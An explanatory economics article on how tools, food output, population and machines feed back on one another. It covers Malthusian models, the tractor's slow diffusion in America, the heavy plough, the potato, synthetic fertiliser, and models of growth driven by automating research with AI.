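# Endogenous automation and growth: how tools, food, population and machines feed back on one another

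## What is the loop between tools, food and people?

In the population loop, better tools raise food output, the extra food supports more people, and more people produce better tools. Economists use this loop to explain why, over thousands of years, the human economy tended to grow faster the larger it became. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*), whereas the earliest doublings must have taken millennia. Economists now apply similar reasoning to automation, in which machines take over steps of production from people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, place hoes, horse-drawn ploughs, tractors, satellite guidance and artificial intelligence in a single line of development.

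The loop joins three causal claims, and any one of them could be true while the others are false:

- Better tools raise food output. A new tool might instead save work and leave the harvest as it was.
- More food supports more people. Families might instead eat better and have no more children than before.
- More people lead to better tools. A larger population contains more potential inventors, which is the reason Kremer (1993) gives in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. The economist Ester Boserup had a different reason: crowding forces people to adopt new methods.

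### How strong is the loop?

An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links. The paper is about AI research, but the same arithmetic applies to farming. Suppose that 1% better tools raise food output by 1%, that 1% more food raises the population by 1%, and that 1% more people raise the yearly flow of improvements to tools by 0.5%. The product is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so 1% better tools raise that yearly flow by 0.5%.

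Now suppose that families use most of the extra food for richer diets, so 1% more food raises the population by only 0.1%. The strength of the loop drops to 0.05. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak link weakens the whole loop in proportion, though a very strong link can make up for it. But if the population does not respond to food at all, the strength is zero, however good the tools and however inventive the people.

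Existing tools can also affect invention directly, by making the next discovery easier or harder. Cunningham and colleagues add this effect to the strength of the loop and compare the total with 1. If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in technology raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, and the growth rate of technology rises without outside help. At 1, the growth rate stays constant. Below 1, the growth rate falls unless something outside the loop keeps adding to the effort.

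### Output, productivity and land

Output is everything an economy or sector produces in a year, valued at constant prices so that inflation does not count as growth. It can rise because people use more inputs (labour, land, machines, materials) or get more out of the same inputs. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of all measured inputs combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that does not come from using more of those inputs.

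In American farming, for example, output grew by 1.52% a year between 1948 and 2023 while total inputs grew by 0.12%, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*. The difference, 1.40% a year, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which reflects better tools only indirectly. A tractor is itself an input, so a farmer who buys one adds to measured inputs, and only the extra output that its cost does not account for shows up as TFP. Better seed and better-organised farms also raise TFP, and good weather can raise it for a year or two.

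The mix of inputs changed far more than the total. Farms used 76% less labour and 28% less land, but 109% more purchased materials and services, such as energy and farm chemicals. Output roughly tripled, so American farms in 2023 produced about thirteen times as much per unit of labour as in 1948, and about four times as much per unit of land.

Labour-saving technology, such as a harvester that brings in the same wheat with a tenth of the workers, cuts the work needed for a given output. Land-saving technology, such as a wheat variety that yields twice as much per hectare, cuts the land needed. Where farmers already cultivate all the good land, the new variety feeds more people, but the harvester alone does not. A tractor may also feed more people, depending partly on what happens to the horses it replaces and the fields that grew their feed.

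Land matters so much because its quantity is nearly fixed. When more people work the same fields with the same tools, each additional worker adds less than the one before. Kremer writes this as

Y = A × p^α × T^(1−α)

where Y is output, A the level of technology, p the population and T the amount of land. The exponent 1 − α is the share of land in output, and Kremer considers one third a generous estimate of it. On that figure, a population that doubles on fixed land produces 59% more in total and 21% less per person. Technology would have to improve by 26% to restore the old standard of living. A Malthusian economy, after the English economist Thomas Malthus, is one in which land is fixed and population grows until income per person returns to a subsistence level.

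### Ideas, machines and people as inputs

Knowledge can outrun fixed land because ideas are non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use one at once without using it up. The economist Paul Romer put this property at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains it by contrasting ideas with objects, which are rival. A plough can turn only one field at a time, but any number of blacksmiths can work from the same plough design. Similarly, one more computer makes one worker more productive, but the code for the first spreadsheet could do so for any number of workers. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not the number of ideas per head. This gives a large population an advantage to weigh against having less land per person.

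A factory owner can double output by building an identical factory across the street and staffing it with equally skilled workers, without having to invent the product again. Since doubling the factory and workforce is enough to double output, doubling the ideas as well must more than double it. Economists call this increasing returns to scale. Fixed land weakens the effect but does not necessarily cancel it. In Kremer's formula, with land's share at one third, doubling both technology and population on the same land multiplies output by about 3.2.

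For growth to speed up, output also has to feed back into the inputs. An input is reproducible if people can increase its quantity by spending output on it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, calls such inputs "accumulable". Machines are reproducible because a society can build more of them instead of consuming everything it makes. Land is not, apart from what people can add by clearing and draining. More output could increase the population when food was scarce, but it does not in rich countries today. Adding only machines brings diminishing returns, just as adding workers to a fixed amount of land does. Once every worker is fully occupied with the existing machines, another machine adds very little.

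A quantity in a growth model is endogenous if the model explains how it changes, and exogenous if the economist takes its values as given. In Robert Solow's 1956 model, capital is endogenous, because people invest part of output in new machines and buildings, but the growth of labour and technology is exogenous. Romer and others later made technology endogenous by treating it as the product of research that people do in response to incentives. The population loop requires population to be endogenous as well. In models of endogenous automation, wages, machine costs and research determine how quickly machines take over tasks, whereas an older model might have assumed a pace. Davidson points out that a model that explains more inputs is more ambitious and so more open to dispute.

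### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Roodman uses a simple numerical example to show what happens when every input is endogenous. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment raises each input to two units. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. With four times the output to invest, the next generation adds four units to each input, which brings each to six and output to 36. Another generation under the same rules would bring each input to 42 and output to 1,764. Output grows fourfold, then ninefold, then 49-fold. Growth cannot accelerate this way in Solow's model, because technology there grows at a fixed rate regardless of output.

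Growth at a fixed rate is exponential, and its doubling time is constant. At 1% a year, a quantity doubles about every 69 years. In hyperbolic growth, the rate itself rises as the quantity grows. In the simplest case, the rate is proportional to the quantity's size. If the rate starts at 1% a year, the first doubling takes 50 years. The quantity is then twice as large and grows at 2% a year, so the next doubling takes 25 years, and the one after that 12.5. These doubling times add up to 100 years (50 + 25 + 12.5 + ...), so under this formula the quantity doubles infinitely many times within a century.

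| Size (now = 1) | Year reached at a constant 1% | Year reached if the growth rate is proportional to size | Growth rate at that point in the proportional case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 50 | 2% |
| 4 | 139 | 75 | 4% |
| 8 | 208 | 87.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 277 | 93.8 | 16% |
| 32 | 347 | 96.9 | 32% |

The two paths stay close for the first 50 years, by which time the exponential one has reached 1.65 and the hyperbolic one 2. Nearly all the divergence comes in the last decade. Growth that keeps accelerating in this way is called explosive growth, although some economists reserve the term for growth above a fixed threshold. Davidson sets the threshold at 30% a year for world output, which the hyperbolic path would cross in year 97.

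Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes both kinds of growth with one formula, in which a quantity A increases by k × A^r per unit of time. Growth is exponential if r = 1, slower than exponential if r is below 1, and hyperbolic if r is above 1, which means A reaches infinity in a finite time. The example above has r = 2. The exponent r is also the total that Cunningham and colleagues compare with 1, so even a loop slightly above that threshold would reach infinity in a finite time if its strength never changed.

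A curve of this sort can describe a long stretch of history well and still fail near its end. Roodman recounts that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population since the birth of Jesus and announced, tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. Ord treats the date at which the curve reaches infinity as a sign that some neglected limit must take over before then.

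One such limit is the time that a single turn of the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Growth can reach infinity on a finite date only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which it cannot do in a loop that runs through people, because children take years to grow up. The doubling from 8 to 16 in the table takes a little over six years, so a child born at the start would still be too young at the end to plough a field or design a better plough. Growth can still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity on a finite date. If the increase in A is proportional to A × log(A), the growth rate rises for ever but A is finite in every year.

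### Why the argument returned with AI

In the modern economy, higher output no longer produces more people. Davidson dates this change in the leading economies to about 1880, after which families had fewer children as output rose. Higher output still produces more machines, but that is not enough to close the loop while machines need people to run them and to invent better ones. AI systems that could do people's work, including research, would close the loop, because more ideas would raise output, higher output would produce more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas. In the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that land was the bottleneck for most of the past, that labour has been the bottleneck since the Industrial Revolution, and that AI could make labour reproducible.

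Machines could enter this loop in two places, production and research. Trammell and Korinek say that machines "self-replicate" when production no longer needs people and "self-improve" when research no longer does. The two can also reinforce each other. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model how progress in one field of research raises productivity in others, and how higher economic output pays for more research. Neither feedback has to wait for children to grow up, but chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a loop that runs through machines also has a generation time.

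## How did the tractor change food output, and why did it take decades to spread?

Between 1910 and 1960, American farmers replaced about 23 million horses and mules with about 4.5 million tractors, which pull and power equipment such as ploughs, planters and harvesters. The switch saved labour, and because tractors run on oil, it also freed land that had been used to grow oats, corn and hay for the animals.

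### Land, timing and labour

Olmstead and Rhode estimate in *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001) that a mature farm horse ate about three acres (1.2 hectares) of crops a year. Between 1880 and 1920, working animals on farms consumed the output of roughly 22% of US harvested cropland, and those in cities and mines another 5%. The area that fed them peaked at 93 million acres in 1915, then fell to 65 million in 1930 and 5 million in 1960. This freed land when farmers had few other ways to gain it. The frontier had closed, and total harvested cropland stopped growing around 1920.

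Olmstead and Rhode credit the tractor with freeing 79 million of these 93 million acres, which increased the cropland available for other uses by about 30%. The other 14 million acres had fed animals that worked off the farm, where motor vehicles replaced them. The 79 million figure is slightly too high, because the remaining animals still needed 5 million acres in 1960 and cars and lorries had taken over some of the farm horse's hauling. But farm horses and mules had also grazed the equivalent of about 80 million acres of pasture in 1910, and by 1960 most of that land supported dairy cows and beef cattle.

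Tractors also raised yields because they were fast. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, explain that speed let farmers wait to plant until the risk of a late frost had passed, and wait to harvest until the crop was ripe. A horse-drawn combine, which cuts and threshes grain in one pass, moved at less than half the speed of one with an engine. A farmer with horses and a large field therefore had to start before the grain was quite ripe, and by the end some of it might have dried out and become hard to cut.

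Tractors saved labour partly by speeding up field work and partly by replacing animals that needed care. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 they saved 940 million hours a year in the fields and 760 million hours of animal care, compared with 1917–21. Olmstead and Rhode had to make their own estimate for the following years. Farmers were then buying new harvesting machines that depended on the tractor's engine, so any division of the saving between tractor and harvester is partly arbitrary. For a lower bound, they credited the tractor with three quarters of the labour saved before the harvest, none of the labour saved during it, and the further reduction in animal care. By 1960 the total was at least 3.44 billion hours a year, equivalent to about 1.72 million full-time workers, or 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910.

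### The American economy of 1954 without tractors

Steckel and White estimate that the United States would have been $29.2 billion poorer in 1954 if its farmers had still used the power sources of 1910, when they had only about 1,000 petrol tractors. That sum was 8% of gross national product (GNP), a measure of the country's total output. They reach the estimate in five steps.

1. **Remove the machines.** An imaginary buyer pays farmers the market value of all their tractors, combines and mechanical pickers, and the knowledge of how to make them disappears. The farmers spend the money on horses and mules. Steckel and White assume that it is just enough, because the machinery and working animals on an acre of crops were worth almost the same in both years after inflation: $12.52 in 1910 and $12.77 in 1954.
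2. **Feed the horses.** At the 1910 rate, 100 acres of crops require 6.8 animals, which eat the produce of about 22 acres. Crop failure claims another 4 acres, so 74 are left for everything else.
3. **Find the land.** The 1954 harvest plus the extra feed would take 429 million acres, when farmers actually harvested 329 million and had just under 400 million that they could have used. Steckel and White therefore give up the crops that went into storage and all exports except cotton. They also assume that people, being poorer, would buy 1.8% less food. After they distribute the crops among the states, the requirement is 382 million acres.
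4. **Find the workers.** With as many workers per acre as each state had in 1909, this land needs 14.4 million people. Farms in 1954 used the equivalent of 5.98 million full-time workers. The other 8.4 million would have to leave industries where they earned $1.65 an hour, at a cost of $27.8 billion in lost output.
5. **Add the smaller items.** The lost exports, crop stocks and grazing land are worth $1.8 billion. Against this, farmers save $0.4 billion in tractor fuel.

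GNP per person roughly doubled between 1910 and 1954, so an 8% gain is a small part of that growth, but it is large for one technology. The economic historian Robert Fogel, whose method Steckel and White follow, estimated the gain from railroads in 1890 at about 1%.

Steckel and White's estimate of 8.4 million workers is nearly five times Olmstead and Rhode's 1.72 million. Farm employment fell by about 6.1 million between 1910 and 1954. Steckel and White hold labour per acre at its 1909 level, which in effect attributes that whole fall to mechanisation, and then add 2.3 million workers for the extra land that horses would require. Olmstead and Rhode instead added up the savings on particular tasks and held the amount of land constant. They also left harvesting machines out of their lower bound, while Steckel and White count these machines as products of the tractor because they depend on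 the same engine.

Steckel and White's method probably overstates the tractor's contribution. It fixes labour at its 1909 level, so it also counts the hauling and travel time saved by cars and lorries, which was about 1.5 billion hours a year by 1944. The $27.8 billion also implies a working year of 2,000 hours, though farm workers in 1910 averaged about 1,860. The deduction for fuel looks low, because Olmstead and Rhode report that farmers spent $1.1 billion on tractor fuel and lubricants in 1955. Correcting the hours and the fuel alone would reduce the total to about 7% of GNP. However, the estimate also omits a benefit of the tractor, which was relief from exhausting work such as lifting a plough out of the soil at the end of every row.

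### Separating the tractor from seed and fertiliser

In the imaginary economy of 1954, farmers keep their modern seed and fertiliser and the yields that come with them. This assumption matters because corn yields had risen from 25.9 bushels an acre in 1909 to 39.1 in 1954, partly because of hybrid seed and partly because farmers had moved corn onto better soils. Wheat yields had risen much less, from 15.4 bushels an acre to 17.7.

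Steckel and White also calculate how much land the higher yields saved. They take the crops that Americans consumed in 1909, scale them up to the population of 1954, and assume that farms still use horses. Growing these crops would have taken 391 million acres at 1954 yields and 498 million at 1909 yields, which is far more than American farmers have ever cultivated. Higher yields therefore saved about 107 million acres, roughly as much as giving up horses, which saved about 100 million (the 429 million in step 3 less the actual 329 million).

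They also overlap, since tractors helped to raise yields. D. Gale Johnson and Robert Gustafson estimated in 1962 that mechanisation caused a third of the century's increase in corn yields. When Steckel and White include this effect, the horse-powered economy would need another 11.5 million acres and half a million more workers, and the gain from the tractor rises from 8% to 8.5% of GNP.

### Why farmers kept their horses

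Despite these advantages, the tractor took about forty years to spread. The figures below are from Olmstead and Rhode.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Farms with horses or mules | Tractors' share of pulling power on farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 4% | about 93% | 11% |
| 1930 | 14% | 80% | 40% |
| 1940 | 23% | 72% | 65% |
| 1950 | 47% | 54% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 72% | 31% | 97% |

For much of this time, farms used tractors alongside draft animals. In 1940, four fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules.

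Early tractors could do only some of the horse's tasks. The first petrol models went on sale in 1902 and weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds (9 to 14 tonnes). Ford's Fordson of 1917 was the first successful small tractor, and in 1922 Henry Ford cut its price from $625 to $395. The Fordson was good at ploughing and pulling harvesting machines through wheat. White, Steckel's co-author, notes that ploughing took about 60% of the power a wheat farmer needed in a year, and often forced farmers to keep one or two extra horses, which a Fordson could replace. But it sat too low to pass over growing corn or cotton, which farmers plant in rows and have to weed during the season.

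*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) cites a 1922 estimate that the common type of tractor could perform 77% of the field operations for grain but only 38% of those for row crops. On a corn farm, the remaining operations still required four to six horses, and five or six could run the whole farm without a tractor. A farmer who bought a tractor would therefore have had to feed nearly as many animals as before.

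International Harvester solved this problem with the Farmall, which it introduced in 1924 and sold widely from 1925. The Farmall's high ground clearance and adjustable wheels let it weed between rows as well as plough and harvest. It also had a power take-off, a rotating shaft through which the engine directly drives the equipment behind the tractor. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, made tractors suitable for hauling. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

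Gross tests this explanation with census data on about 1,000 counties in the Midwest. If the range of tasks was the obstacle, tractors should have spread first where farmers grew wheat and later where they grew corn. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with a tractor rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, and the increase was unrelated to the amount of corn. Between 1930 and 1940, the pattern reversed. These results hold when Gross controls for farm size, local credit conditions, government relief and other influences. In 1940, wheat counties also had many tractors from before 1930, while corn counties had mostly new ones.

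This evidence weakens an older explanation that farmers could not borrow the money to buy tractors. Farmers in North and South Dakota were among the first to buy them, even though lenders there were foreclosing on farms at very high rates. Around 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car, but only 25% had a tractor.

Gross argues that a general-purpose tractor could have arrived sooner. Manufacturers first build for uses where suitable equipment already exists, as it did for wheat. They also invest too little in versatility, because part of the profit from a versatile tractor goes to the companies that make the equipment it pulls. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project that led to the Farmall, and it continued only because the company's president gave it special funds. Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat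 country, the Midwest would have had about a quarter more of them in 1930, saving labour equal to about 10% of the region's hired farm workers.

### Wages, better tractors and cheap horses

Some economists doubt that the spread was slow, given what farmers knew and what they paid. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri model a farmer who can rent any combination of tractors, horses, labour and land, and always chooses the most profitable. Horses need more labour than tractors, so they become relatively expensive when wages rise. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Tractors also improved. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an index of tractor quality from the prices and features of nearly every model on sale, and it more than doubled between 1920 and 1955.

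Given actual wages, prices and interest rates, Manuelli and Seshadri's model closely tracks the historical number of tractors. When they hold wages at their 1910 level, the model has about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s. When they instead hold tractor quality at its 1910 level, the model has far too few in every decade, especially after 1940. They chose some of the model's parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so the real test is its fit in the years between.

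Gross objects that a single index of quality for the whole country misses the main point, since before the Farmall a tractor could not replace a corn farmer's horses at any price. Wages also play a smaller role in Olmstead and Rhode's statistical analysis. In data for the 48 states from 1920 to 1959, the falling cost of tractors and fuel relative to wages explains about 22% of the increase in their measure of adoption, and larger farms explain about 8%. The rest came with the passage of time, and they attribute it largely to better designs and the spread of information. Together, the studies suggest that the range of tasks a tractor could do determined which farms could use one before the 1930s, and that higher wages sped up the final switch in the 1940s.

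Neither cause fully explains why farmers kept so many horses they could have done without. Olmstead and Rhode point out that a horse, like a machine, is durable capital and may work for well over a decade. As demand for horses fell, so did their price, and by 1925 it was less than half its 1915 level, adjusted for inflation. Feed also became cheaper because tractors increased the supply of crops. Farmers who already had horses, or could buy them cheaply, therefore had less reason to switch to tractors.

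The collapse of horse breeding shows that the switch to tractors was settled while horses still supplied most of the pulling power on farms. Olmstead and Rhode study breeding with the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising one, much as economists use Tobin's q to study investment in machines. When the ratio is low, raising a foal does not pay. They find that a lasting 10% fall in the ratio reduced the number of foals relative to the number of horses by about 7% to 9%. Around 1930, breeders were producing only half the foals needed to maintain the animal population. The average working animal was about 9 years old in 1923 and over 12 in 1935. Since the mid-1920s, horses had usually made up only 15% to 30% of the new pulling power that farmers acquired each year.

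Cheap horses also delayed the tractor in places where few farms had one. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, horse prices halved between 1920 and 1925 because animals from northern farms and cities were flooding the national market. Only 1.3% of farms in those states had a tractor at the time. Some Californian tractor dealers took horses in part exchange and shipped them to the South. Until a mechanical cotton picker was available, Southern landowners also needed many workers at harvest time, and they secured them through year-long sharecropping contracts. Because those workers were on the farm all year, using a tractor for other tasks would have saved little.

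Manuelli and Seshadri disagree with Olmstead and Rhode about the importance of horse prices. In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, holding horse prices at the 1910 level makes almost no difference, because the price of the animal is a small part of the cost of using it. But the model treats feed as a separate operating cost, so this experiment does not test the part of Olmstead and Rhode's argument that depends on cheaper feed.

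### Cheaper food and fewer farmers

People do not eat much more when they become richer or food becomes cheaper. Steckel and White assume that a 10% rise in income increases food consumption by 2%. When farmers produce more than people want to eat, prices fall, farm incomes fall with them, and some farmers leave for other work. Farming employed about a third of American workers in 1909 and a tenth in 1954.

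The change was already visible in the 1920s. In *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, Boone and Wilse-Samson describe how Americans' worries shifted from a "food problem" of farms failing to keep up with a growing population to a "farm problem" of low incomes and a shrinking farm population, which had peaked in 1916. The tractor was only one cause. Demand for American crops had soared during the First World War and collapsed afterwards, when few farms had a tractor.

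Boone and Wilse-Samson find that during the Great Depression of the 1930s, the most mechanised farming areas lost people and farm jobs, and many of those who left moved to poorer, less mechanised farms because the cities had no work for them. The effect of tractors also depended on age. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed individuals through the census from 1910 to 1930. Where tractors arrived, people who had already been adult farm workers in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930, and many had left the labour force. Those who had been children on farms were more likely to work in agriculture, presumably because they had learned to use the new machines.

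The tractor is strong evidence that better tools raise food output, even where land is scarce. Its largest effect on the food supply came from freeing millions of acres that had grown feed for horses, and historians can measure that area separately from the gains due to seed and fertiliser.

The tractor is much weaker evidence that more food leads to more people. The American population grew by 80% between 1910 and 1954, and Steckel and White think that without tractors and higher yields, food prices would have kept rising and fewer immigrants would have come, so the tractor may have removed a limit on population. But in a Malthusian economy, families would have grown until they had used up the extra food. Americans instead used much of the horses' former pasture for cattle, spent more of their income on things other than food, and had large stocks of unsold crops by the early 1950s.

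## Does more food lead to more people?

In 1798, Malthus expected extra food to end up feeding extra people, but this did not happen in America after farmers adopted tractors. His theory assumes that land is fixed and that people raise more surviving children when their incomes rise.

### The Malthusian equilibrium

In Kremer's formula, with L for the population and γ for land's share, output is

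Y = A × T^γ × L^(1−γ)

where A is productivity and T is land. Dividing by L gives income per person:

y = A × (T/L)^γ

Let y* be subsistence income, the level at which the population neither grows nor shrinks. When income is above y*, the population grows, each person has less land to work with, and income falls. When income is below y*, the population shrinks and income recovers. The population therefore settles where A × (T/L)^γ = y*, which means

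L = T × (A/y*)^(1/γ)

Twice as much land supports twice as many people. Productivity has a larger effect because it is raised to the power 1/γ, where γ is land's share. If that share is one third, the exponent is 3, so doubling productivity multiplies the population by 2³ = 8. Productivity contributes a factor of 2 to output and the larger workforce a factor of 8^(2/3) = 4, so output also rises eightfold and income per person ends up where it started.

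Subsistence income does not have to mean hunger. In the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011), parents spend a fixed fraction of their income on children, and the population is stable when that money pays for one surviving child per adult. If children cost more to raise, or parents choose to spend a smaller share of their income on them, subsistence income, y*, is higher, and the population is smaller and permanently richer.

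The same rule for family size gives the path to the new equilibrium. The table starts when productivity doubles, with land's share again at one third.

| Generations since productivity doubled | Income per person (subsistence = 1) | Population (starting level = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 7.7 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 8.0 |

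People are better off for several generations, so a Malthusian economy can have long periods of prosperity. The prosperity lasts longer if family size responds less strongly to income than in this example.

### Crowded but not richer: the world before 1500

If Malthus was right, technologically advanced countries before the Industrial Revolution should have been more densely populated than others, but not richer. Ashraf and Galor test this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Since a larger population might produce better technology, they need a measure of technology that population at the time could not have influenced. They use the number of years since people in a country took up farming, which in most places happened thousands of years earlier. Countries that started farming early also had more advanced writing, metalwork and transport in the years 1 and 1000.

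The table gives the estimated effect of a 1% longer history of farming. The estimates control for land quality, latitude, access to water and differences between continents.

| Year | Population density, all countries | Population density, countries with income data | Income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.93% (128 countries) | +1.01% (29) | +0.11% (29) |
| 1000 | +1.48% (142) | +0.83% (26) | +0.07% (26) |
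| 1500 | +1.09% (147) | +1.34% (31) | +0.16% (31) |

All the effects on population density are statistically significant, but none of the effects on income are. In 1500, land that was 1% more productive similarly supported 0.58% more people per square kilometre, with almost no difference in income.

Some other advantage might have led a country both to farm early and to become crowded. Ashraf and Galor therefore use only the variation in farming dates that comes from the number of local wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The estimated effect on density in 1500 then rises to 2.08%.

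The evidence on density is much stronger than the evidence on income. With only 31 countries, the estimate for 1500 can't rule out an income effect of up to about 0.4%, which is small compared with the effect on density. When Ashraf and Galor give populous countries more weight, the income effect for the year 1000 doubles to 0.14% and is borderline statistically significant. The income figures, compiled by the economic historian Angus Maddison, are also rough. The test would be circular if he had filled gaps by assuming that incomes were near subsistence, but he denied doing so.

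### The heavy plough

The heavy plough is a more direct test of whether a better tool leads to more people. Older ploughs scratched the surface and worked well on the light soils of the Mediterranean. The heavy plough has a mouldboard, a curved plate that turns the soil over. This buries weeds and leaves ridges that drain wet ground, so farmers could cultivate the fertile clay of northern Europe. They also no longer had to plough each field a second time at right angles.

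*The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013) compares 268 European regions between 500 and 1300. If the plough mattered, regions with a lot of fertile clay should have pulled ahead after it came into wide use around the year 1000, and not before. As expected, the estimated advantage of clay is close to zero in the early centuries and grows from about 900. Land suitable for potatoes, which Europeans did not yet have, gave no such advantage. Andersen and colleagues attribute 7.7% of the increase in population density between 900 and 1300 to the plough, and 14.3% of the increase in the number of cities per square kilometre.

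The population figure is the weaker of the two. No European country held a modern census before the eighteenth century, so the regional densities come from national guesses that researchers divided among regions using geographical weights. This method itself makes the figures for neighbouring regions similar. When Andersen and colleagues allow for this, the effect on density over the whole period is no longer significant at the 5% level, but the effect on cities still is. Their 2016 published version, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe*, emphasises urbanisation, and especially better data from Denmark, where counties with more fertile clay became more urban.

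### The potato

Few tools saved as much land as the potato, which Europeans brought from South America. *The Potato's Contribution to Population and Urbanization* (Nunn and Qian, 2011) cites a survey of English farms in the 1760s in which an acre of potatoes yielded about three times as much food energy as an acre of grain. A family of two adults and three small children could live on half an acre of potatoes, but needed 1.4 acres of barley or 1.7 acres of wheat. Potatoes took more work per acre, though probably no more per calorie.

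European farmers began to grow potatoes widely around 1700. Nunn and Qian compare 130 countries in Europe, Asia, Africa and Oceania between 1000 and 1900 by how much of their land suits the crop. They use suitability rather than actual planting because population growth might itself have led farmers to plant potatoes. Before 1700, the populations of countries with more suitable land grew no faster than others. Afterwards they did, and their lead widened steadily until 1900. On average, 1% more suitable land raised the population by 0.032%.

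This effect looks tiny, but some countries had far more suitable land than others. The population of these countries grew about 2.5-fold between 1700 and 1900, and Nunn and Qian calculate that it would have grown only about 1.9-fold without potatoes. They measure growth in logarithms, and on that scale the potato accounts for 26% of the increase.

The main difficulty is that much of the world's potato land is in Europe, which was growing faster than other continents for other reasons. When Nunn and Qian compare countries only with others on the same continent, the effect falls from 0.032% to 0.020%. Villalobos and Sevilla (2023), in *Potatoes*, reran the main calculations and concluded that potatoes still account for about a sixth of the growth under this lower estimate. Their range of one sixth to one quarter is more credible than the single figure of 26%.

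Villalobos and Sevilla also calculate a strictly Malthusian response, in which the population grows until it absorbs all the extra food. If a fifth of the land suits potatoes and potatoes yield three times as much as grain, the population should be 40% larger. The estimates imply that potatoes made it about 16% to 27% larger by 1900. This suggests that roughly half of the potential extra food went to supporting a larger population, although the comparison is crude because farmers did not plant potatoes on all the suitable land.

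Nunn and Qian also find that French soldiers from villages fully suited to potatoes became about half an inch (1.3 cm) taller, and that potatoes explain around a third of the growth in the share of people living in cities. The effect on cities appeared 50 to 100 years after the effect on population. One explanation is that the extra food at first mostly fed a larger population and raised incomes only in the nineteenth century, as the Malthusian response weakened.

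### Food and luxuries

The economist Lemin Wu argues in *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* that the Malthusian model alone cannot explain why living standards stayed flat for so long. The standard model has only one product, but Wu divides production into subsistence goods, such as grain, which help people raise more children, and luxuries, such as silk or music, which people enjoy but which do not increase the population.

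A simplified version of his argument extends the formula above. Suppose that people use a fraction s of their land and labour to produce food, with productivity A, and the rest to produce luxuries, with productivity B. The population adjusts until food per person is at its subsistence level, f*. This gives

L = T × (s × A/f*)^(1/γ)

luxuries per person = f* × ((1 − s)/s) × (B/A)

If luxury productivity (B) doubles, everyone permanently has twice as many luxuries, but the population stays the same because B does not appear in the formula for population. If food productivity (A) doubles instead, the population grows eightfold (with γ at one third) and luxuries per person fall by half, because each person has less land. If tastes change so that people use 70% of their resources for food instead of 80%, the population falls by a third and luxuries per person rise by 71%.

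Living standards in this model stay flat only if B and A grow at the same rate. If B had grown just 0.1% a year faster than A, people would have had about 4.5 times as many luxuries after 1,500 years. Wu attributes the balance to selection between groups. Societies that were good at producing food became populous and sent out more migrants, who spread their techniques and customs at the expense of societies that preferred luxuries.

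Ashraf and Galor's evidence partly answers this. As an alternative to the date when farming began, they use an index of technology that covers communications, industry and transport as well as agriculture. Countries where this index rose more between 1000 BC and AD 1 had faster growth in population density over the next thousand years, but not in income. So broad technological progress, not just progress in farming, seems to have led to more people without making them much richer. But metal tools and carts also help farmers, so the index does not measure luxuries alone. Wu also accepts that living standards were flat, and the data confirm this pattern but cannot establish his explanation, that population growth alone produced it.

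In the population loop, a tool's effect depends on its purpose. A better plough could increase the population, but a better way to weave silk would do so only if it helped people produce food or keep their children alive.

### How many people does fertiliser feed?

Plants need nitrogen, which farmers long supplied mainly through manure and crops such as clover. In the early twentieth century, chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed* collects several similar estimates of how many people depend on this fertiliser. Vaclav Smil put the share at about 40% of humanity around 2000. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues put it at 44% in 2000 and 48% in 2008. Lorenzo Rosa and Paolo Gabrielli estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed about 3.8 billion people in 2019, roughly half the world.

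These estimates describe how much the world's population depends on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser. Researchers work out how many people farms could feed without it and attribute the rest of the population to the fertiliser. This is good evidence that if the fertiliser disappeared, the world could not feed everyone with its present diets and farming methods.

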